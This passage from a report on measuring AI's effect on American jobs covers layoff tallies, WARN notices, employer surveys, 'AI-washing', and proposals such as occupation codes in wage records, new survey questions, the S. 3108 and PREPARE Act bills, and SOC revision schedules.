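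This method can also be wrong. If imports grew fastest in industries already declining because of automation, it would count some jobs lost to automation as lost to imports. The economists reduced this risk by also looking at global trade patterns, because troubles in American factories are unlikely to explain why China sells more to many countries at once.

The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that employers hid six-sevenths of their offshoring. A call centre that moved to India or a car-parts plant that moved to Mexico belongs only in the first count, while a furniture maker that moved nothing but lost its customers to Chinese rivals belongs only in the second.

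The first count also missed some offshoring. Levine (2010), in *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing*, warned that it left out small firms and layoffs of fewer than 50 people, and so probably missed many white-collar jobs, such as those of accounting clerks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged that the count also excluded companies that expanded abroad without dismissing anyone at home.

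Even employers that had moved work abroad often couldn't say how many layoffs resulted. In 2011 they reported 59 such moves but could give layoff figures for only 25, which together eliminated 3,826 jobs. If the other 34 moves led to as many layoffs on average, the total for the year would have been about 9,000.

In the first quarter of 2004, employers attributed 4,633 of 182,456 job losses, or 2.5%, to work moved abroad. PLANSPONSOR's *DoL* (2004) reported this under a headline that described the effect of overseas outsourcing on jobs as limited. The figure suggested that few large layoffs involved offshoring, but it couldn't measure how many jobs were lost to foreign competition.

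### Losses that begin at another company

Employers' stated reasons for layoffs help to explain the gap. These are some of the reasons they gave in 2010:

| Reason | Workers who lost their jobs |
|---|---|
| Slack work or insufficient demand | 161,769 |
| Reorganisation or restructuring | 47,241 |
| Cost cutting | 39,577 |
| Contract cancellation | 23,861 |
| Import competition | 1,199 |
| Automation or technological advances | 1,002 |
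| Employer did not know | 175,502 |
| Employer refused to answer | 80,333 |
| **All layoffs, including seasonal ones** | 1,257,134 |

If we take the table literally, automation caused fewer than one in a thousand of these job losses. But employers who gave no reason accounted for 20% of them.

Some of the reasons also describe only what the employer could see. Suppose a shop chain starts to buy its tables from China. Its American supplier sees orders fall and reports "insufficient demand". The sawmill that sold wood to the supplier reports the same thing, and may not know that imports were involved. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a technology affects a firm's employment partly through the choices of its customers, suppliers and competitors, so asking the firm about its own decisions cannot capture the full effect.

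The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose two insurers employ 100 people each. The first uses AI to process claims, lowers its prices and wins so many customers from the second that it grows to 110 employees, while the second shrinks to 70. Asked how AI has affected the number of people they employ, the first says it has added ten jobs, and the second says there has been no effect because it doesn't use AI. Their answers add up to a gain of ten jobs, although the two companies together have lost twenty.

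### Factory workers on an agency's payroll

Companies can also move work to another employer without relocating it. In the 1990s, American manufacturers increasingly got production workers from staffing agencies instead of employing them directly. Industry statistics classify workers by what their employer does, so an assembler who moved to an agency's payroll was counted under employment services instead of manufacturing, even if she kept the same place on the assembly line.

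According to the Congressional Research Service, the shift to agency workers was large enough to affect whether production jobs in manufacturing appeared to rise or fall. Suppose factories cut their own production staff from 100,000 to 97,000, while the agency workers on their lines increase from 2,000 to 8,000. Manufacturing appears to lose 3,000 production jobs, although 3,000 more people are doing the work.

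Here a count by occupation is more reliable than a count by industry, because the woman is an assembler no matter who employs her. Outsourcing could distort studies of AI that rely on wage records that don't list occupations, such as Meng and Chen's. If insurers handed their claims work to outside contractors in a less exposed industry, employment in exposed industries would fall even if every claims clerk kept working.

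### Announced layoffs that cite AI

The best-known tally of job cuts that employers attribute to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. According to Levine, the company compiles layoff announcements from newspapers, trade publications, company statements and filings with the financial regulator. The figures below come from Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and, for May, CME Group (2026).

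| | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023, 142,393 of them this year. AI's share of all cuts has risen so steeply partly because cuts for other reasons have halved. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, this year's AI cuts would have been 12% of the total.

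The monthly figures fluctuate because a few large companies can dominate them. In November Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose from 1,380 a year earlier to 15,790, so Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of them. If Challenger listed all of the company's cuts under AI, one company's plan for the next four years would make up most of the month's AI total.

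These are also plans, and Levine notes that companies may not carry them out. Nobody systematically checks whether they do.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, who says that labour data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. Challenger's figures are compatible with this, because even if every cut attributed to AI this year had already happened, the total would be less than 0.1% of American jobs, too few to stand out in national employment data.

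### Notices that never mention AI

Employers planning large layoffs must also warn workers and state officials in advance, under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. Since March 2025, New York's notice form has included a mandatory checkbox for job losses related to "technological innovation or automation" (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). Employers who tick it must then say which technology was involved.

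A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. Yet Challenger attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025. If just 5% of those cuts were in New York, they would have affected about 2,700 workers.

Some of those cuts may have been too small or too gradual to require a notice, or may never have happened. Companies also make announcements partly for their investors, whereas a WARN notice is a legal document for the state and the workers about to lose their jobs. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb blames a lack of clear guidance on what counts.

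The number of layoffs attributed to AI can depend heavily on the definition used. Suppose an insurer closes an office of 300 people, mainly because sales have fallen, but 40 of the jobs go because software now reads the claims. The right count is 40, but none of the following methods would produce it. New York's form asks whether technology contributed, so the insurer should tick the box on a notice covering all 300. California's new law, which takes effect in July 2027, applies when AI or other automated technology causes the layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so the insurer might reasonably disclose nothing. Challenger seems to list each cut under a single reason, so it could record either 300 AI cuts or none.

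### What businesses tell the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks, reaches businesses that have not announced any layoffs. Since 2025 it has included questions on whether businesses use generative AI, what they use it for, and whether their use of AI is increasing or decreasing their total employment.

This question is better than one about layoffs because a business can count a post it decided not to fill. But to answer accurately, a manager has to know how many people the business would have employed without AI. An insurer whose staff has stayed at 100 might well report no effect, even if it would otherwise have hired 20 more people to handle new customers.

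A count of businesses can also give a misleading picture of jobs. In the figures Palagashvili cited, more than 95% of firms that use AI reported no change in employment. Suppose 95 of 100 such firms have ten employees each and cut nobody, while the other five have 1,000 each and cut a tenth of their staff. Then 95% of the firms would report no change, even though the 100 firms together had cut about 8% of their jobs. Weighting the answers by employment would solve this problem.

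The survey has a lower response rate than the government's main employer surveys, so changes in its results may partly reflect which businesses replied. Its big advantage is that researchers can link the answers to each business's employment records over time and compare what managers said about AI with how many people they later employed.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

The Congressional Research Service reports suspicions that some employers blamed AI for job cuts in 2025 to appear innovative, when the real causes were slow sales, earlier over-hiring or changes in government policy. Critics call this "AI-washing".

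The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Many technology companies could have given a less flattering explanation than AI. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, attributed the industry's job losses to both AI and over-hiring during the previous decade. A company that cut jobs for both reasons can truthfully mention only AI.

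The timing also suggests that employers changed how they explained layoffs. HR Dive reported that employers explicitly attributed only 75 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2025, so nearly all of the year's 54,836 AI-attributed cuts came in the second half. AI improved during 2025, but hardly enough to displace 700 times as many people in the second half as in the first.

But some of that jump may have corrected an earlier undercount. Employers had attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology more broadly in the first half of the year, and Andy Challenger suspected that some of those listed as "technological update" were due to AI. Moving them to the AI category, much like retitling programmers as developers, would raise the AI count without changing how many people lost their jobs to technology.

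Employers also have reasons to avoid mentioning AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that they may want to prevent staff from resisting the technology, or may worry about proposals to tax its use. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that blaming AI carries "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers may have left the AI checkbox on New York's WARN notices blank for such reasons, or because AI played little part in those layoffs.

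Both motives are plausible, and one company could have one when addressing shareholders and the other when addressing staff. So Challenger's total isn't a reliable minimum or maximum for the number of layoffs due to AI.

### Jobs that end without a layoff

Even if employers were honest, these tallies would miss many lost jobs, because a layoff count excludes people who leave and are not replaced. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims clerks, a fifth of whom leave each year, and it stops hiring once its software can read the forms. After two years it has 128 clerks. It has cut 72 jobs, more than a third of the total, without an announcement, a WARN notice or an unemployment insurance claim from a dismissed worker.

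AI may be reducing employment mainly by leading employers to hire fewer people, which would fit the weaker hiring of young workers in the ADP payroll data. Crane and Soto's estimate of 500,000 coding jobs that never appeared is more than twice the number of job cuts, across all occupations, that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Their estimate may be too high, but the layoff tallies can't show that because they don't count people who were never hired.

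## Proposals to repair the data

Most proposals to improve American data on AI and jobs would either add occupations to records that lack them or add questions about AI to surveys that already record occupations. Several are now bills in Congress, though none seems to have got out of committee.

Congress has so far only encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to "evaluate the impact of artificial intelligence on the economy", including jobs lost and created. The request, in a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, names no survey and sets no deadline. In March 2026 nine U.S. senators wrote to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau, urging them to act on the request and suggesting changes to three surveys. The Labor Department told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that it was reviewing the letter.

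| Measure | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request to evaluate AI's effect on jobs | Enacted, not binding |
| AI questions in Census Bureau surveys | Begun |
| Revision of the SOC for 2028 | Begun, final list due in 2027 |
| AI questions in the American Time Use Survey | Planned for January 2027 |
| Occupations in wage records | Collected by some states, proposed for the rest |
| Occupations in the survey of hires and departures | Proposed |
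| AI questions in the CPS | Proposed |
| Quarterly company reports on AI and jobs (S. 3108) | Bill in committee |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) | Bill in committee |

### Occupations in wage records

Most states do not require employers to give each worker's occupation in the wage records they file for unemployment insurance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) recommends adding occupation, hours and place of work to these records. Beech reports that a growing number of states already collect some of these details.

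This would nearly eliminate sampling error, because the records would include almost every employee in an occupation each quarter, while the CPS reaches only about forty per 100,000. The records would also show losses that layoff tallies miss. If an insurer stopped replacing claims clerks who left, researchers could see the number of clerks fall and which jobs the departing clerks took next. Data on hours would show when a secretary's working week had fallen from 40 hours to 25.

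The records would still leave out freelancers, and they would not show why a job had disappeared or how the work had changed. The occupation codes would also contain errors. In an employer survey, coders can often ask the employer to clarify an answer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. Nobody could do that for every worker each quarter. A payroll department would probably choose a code when a worker joined and then repeat it, so a claims clerk whose job gradually became that of an adjuster could stay coded as a clerk for years.

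An update to payroll software could also move thousands of clerks to another occupation code in a single quarter, as a change in a survey's coding software can. Researchers might trust the resulting fall in the recorded number of clerks more than a similar fall in a survey, because the payroll data cover almost everyone.

The Foundation acknowledges that matching job titles to occupation codes is difficult and would burden firms, but suggests that language models could help. Models would make the matching cheaper, but a model given only the title "program coordinator" cannot determine which of two jobs the worker does. Common standards would also help, because figures from a state that collects codes are hard to compare with those from a state that collects titles. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department develop such standards.

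Privacy is another difficulty. The Census Bureau links wage records through Social Security numbers, and adding occupation and workplace would reveal more about each person. Even a table without names could expose the pay of a town's only translator, so agencies would have to withhold some figures for small occupations and places. That would remove part of the added detail.

States control these records, so getting them to adopt a common standard would take a federal law, federal money or persuasion. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which U.S. Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, is more cautious. It would have the Census Bureau run a pilot measuring how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 that matter for understanding AI. The bureau could use surveys, private payroll data and small state projects that collect job titles or codes. It would have 18 months to publish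 the first results, but could instead publish a report explaining why the series was impractical or too expensive.

### Hires and departures by occupation

The nine senators also wanted the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which asks employers each month how many people they have hired and how many have left, to record occupations. The survey could then show whether insurers are dismissing clerks or have stopped recruiting them, which a count of workers in each occupation cannot. Its results would also be available sooner than those of OEWS.

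The Foundation for American Innovation opposes the idea, mainly because the survey is too small. Beech gives its sample as about 16,000 establishments, but only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month. Suppose 200 of those respondents employ claims clerks and each hires one every three months. The survey would record about 67 such hires a month, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by a quarter. Pooling a year of answers would reduce this noise but make the results much slower to arrive.

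Employers would also have to look up the occupation and pay of everyone they hired or lost, whereas they now report only totals. Some would probably stop replying, which would worsen the existing figures on hires and departures. The Foundation's preference for wage records is convincing for detailed occupations. But it might still be practical for JOLTS to collect data on a few broad groups, such as office workers, and this would provide an earlier warning than wage records.

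The senators also suggested asking how many hires, vacancies and layoffs were directly related to AI. Those answers would have the same weaknesses as employers' other explanations for job cuts. In June 2026 three senators introduced the AI DATA Act, which would authorise and modernise JOLTS and two other surveys. The bill would also require quarterly AI questions in the Census Bureau's business survey for ten years, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact* (2026).

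### Compulsory reports on AI and jobs

Two other bills rely directly on employers' explanations. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), or S. 3108, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report four numbers every quarter:

1. workers laid off substantially because AI had replaced or automated their functions
2. workers hired substantially because of AI
3. posts occupied in the previous quarter that the employer had decided not to fill because of AI
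4. workers in retraining because of AI

The Labor Department would decide which private companies also had to report.

The third number improves on a layoff tally because it could include claims clerks whom an insurer never replaced. But it covers only jobs someone recently held. If the insurer doubled its business and used AI instead of hiring another 100 clerks, it would not report those 100 jobs.

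The bill requires companies to give industry codes but not occupation codes. The published figures could therefore show that insurers had cut jobs because of AI, but not whether those jobs were held by clerks, programmers or managers. Adding occupations would make the figures more useful but more expensive to produce. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to report.

The PREPARE Act would add information about AI to the notices employers must already send before mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor", the notice would have to describe the technology and estimate the percentage of job losses due to it. An insurer laying off 300 people, 40 of them because software now reads the claims, could report 13%. That is much more informative than New York's checkbox, though the insurer might decide that 13% was not substantial and leave AI out. The Labor Department would have to issue guidance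 on what counts as substantial. Employers would only have to estimate in good faith, which limits the burden on them but means their estimates could differ widely.

### Questions for workers

The Census Bureau has already begun asking workers about AI. In March 2026, about 55% said they had used it on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Among those who had used it in the previous week, 31% said it had saved them one or two hours. For someone who works 40 hours, two hours is 5% of the week. The answers cannot show whether workers spent that time on other tasks or whether their employers eventually needed fewer people.

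The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three questions to the CPS every month: whether workers use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. An annual supplement would cover whether AI had changed workers' tasks or the size of their team, which would reveal some task drift. Researchers could then compare users with non-users in the same occupation, instead of treating everyone in it as equally exposed to AI.

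These questions would not correct the occupation codes. Answers about AI could also be wrong, because a husband who answers for his wife may not know whether she used a chatbot last month.

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades, is due to start interviewing a new group in 2027. If the survey included questions about AI, researchers could follow young people whom occupation counts miss because they wanted office work but never got it. But the first useful results would take years, and researchers would learn little from them about older workers.

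The most advanced federal plan would add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe what they did the previous day. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics invited comments on the questions until 8 September. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the questions would run for two years from January 2027 and cover which tasks people use AI for. When the plan was published, the Bureau still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

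This survey could link AI use to how long people work, but it is too small to study most occupations. The Department of Labor's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; American Time Use Survey* puts the sample at 8,520 respondents a year. That would include about three people from an occupation of 100,000, and only about eighty of the 2.6 million customer service representatives. The diary also usually records time at work just as "work", so the survey would need the new questions to show which tasks had changed.

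Improving a survey question can make trends harder to follow. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that measured AI use jumped from about 10% of firms to about 18% when the Census Bureau widened a question in its business survey in November 2025. The old question asked whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, while the new one asked about use in any business function.

The wider question also makes it harder to interpret what firms report about jobs. The share reporting that AI had reduced their employment fell from 2.6% in early 2024 to 2.0% two years later, but the new wording could lower the share even if AI's effect on jobs had not weakened. Suppose that 3 of every 100 firms covered by the old question had cut jobs, and that the new question covered 80 more firms, none of which had. The share would fall from 3% to 1.7% without any firm changing its behaviour. Putting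 each version of a question to half the sample for a few months would show how much of a change came from the wording.

### Revising the occupation list more often

The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers want the SOC revised more often so that new kinds of work appear sooner. The current revision began in June 2024 with a notice requesting public comments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* states that a second notice will set out the recommended changes, a third will announce the final list in 2027, and agencies will start to use it in 2028. As of January 2026 the second notice had no date, and it does not seem to have appeared since. That leaves little time for the public to comment and for officials to respond.

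The new occupations will take longer still to reach the main employment surveys. If the delays are like those after the 2018 revision, the CPS would adopt the new list in 2030 and OEWS would finish switching to it in 2031. After 2028, the Office of Management and Budget plans to consider further revisions only every ten years.

Officials have good reasons to revise the SOC slowly. The last revision took more than five years, and officials time revisions to follow updates to the industry list so that surveys can change both lists at about the same time. The SOC's rules also call for continuity wherever possible. Even a faster schedule would not capture every new job, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau must be able to measure an occupation before it can join the list. For example, a few hundred people checking AI's decisions on insurance claims would be too few for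 a household survey to find.

The table shows the trade-off if new occupations emerge at a steady rate. It leaves out the time needed to agree on a new list of occupations and adopt it. OEWS combines three years of survey answers, so the first two annual estimates after a change mix the old and new lists.

| Years between revisions | Average wait for a new occupation | Breaks in 30 years | OEWS estimates that use a single list |
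|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 3 | 8 in 10 |
| 5 | 2½ years | 6 | 3 in 5 |
| 3 | 1½ years | 10 | 1 in 3 |

Double coding would make frequent revisions much less damaging, but it requires large samples. If about 30% of an old occupation belongs in a new one, statisticians need roughly 900 coded workers to estimate that share to within three percentage points. For a hundred divided occupations, that means coding 90,000 workers under both lists. Household surveys keep people's descriptions of their work, so coders can use them again. If an employer has reported only the number of workers in each occupation, the agency would have to ask the employer again.

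A cheaper compromise would be to subdivide existing occupations in the years between main revisions, without moving work from one occupation to another. If the SOC separated people who check AI's decisions from the rest of an "All Other" category, researchers could add the two counts to recover the old series. This would suit new work that fits inside one existing occupation, but not jobs that combine parts of several.

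### Money and response rates

Most of these proposals would add work for agencies that already struggle to get survey responses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey* gives a response rate of about 36%. Manning and Mance report in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that response to the monthly payroll survey has also fallen. If extra questions discourage more people from responding, they could make the existing figures less reliable as well as produce unreliable new ones.

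Woods and Denton (2025) warned in a December memo, *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*, that adding questions would make the survey longer, more expensive and more burdensome. Seven months later, the Bureau proposed the AI questions anyway. Asking them for only two years limits the cost, but they could stop before AI's effects on work become clear.

Some of the bills would reduce the burden by using data that companies already hold. The PREPARE Act would let AI developers and other firms share anonymised data voluntarily, and would bar the government from using it to enforce regulations. That protection might encourage firms to volunteer, but the firms that did could still differ from those that did not. The Labor Department is also building a research hub to bring together government and private data. In April 2026 its chief innovation officer told FedScoop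 that the hub was nearly finished.

The PREPARE Act would authorise about $53.5 million through 2030, including $24 million for forecasts and forecasting prizes. Congress would still have to provide the money in later spending laws. The bill authorises no additional money for the new survey questions or for the pilot that would track workers as they move between occupations.
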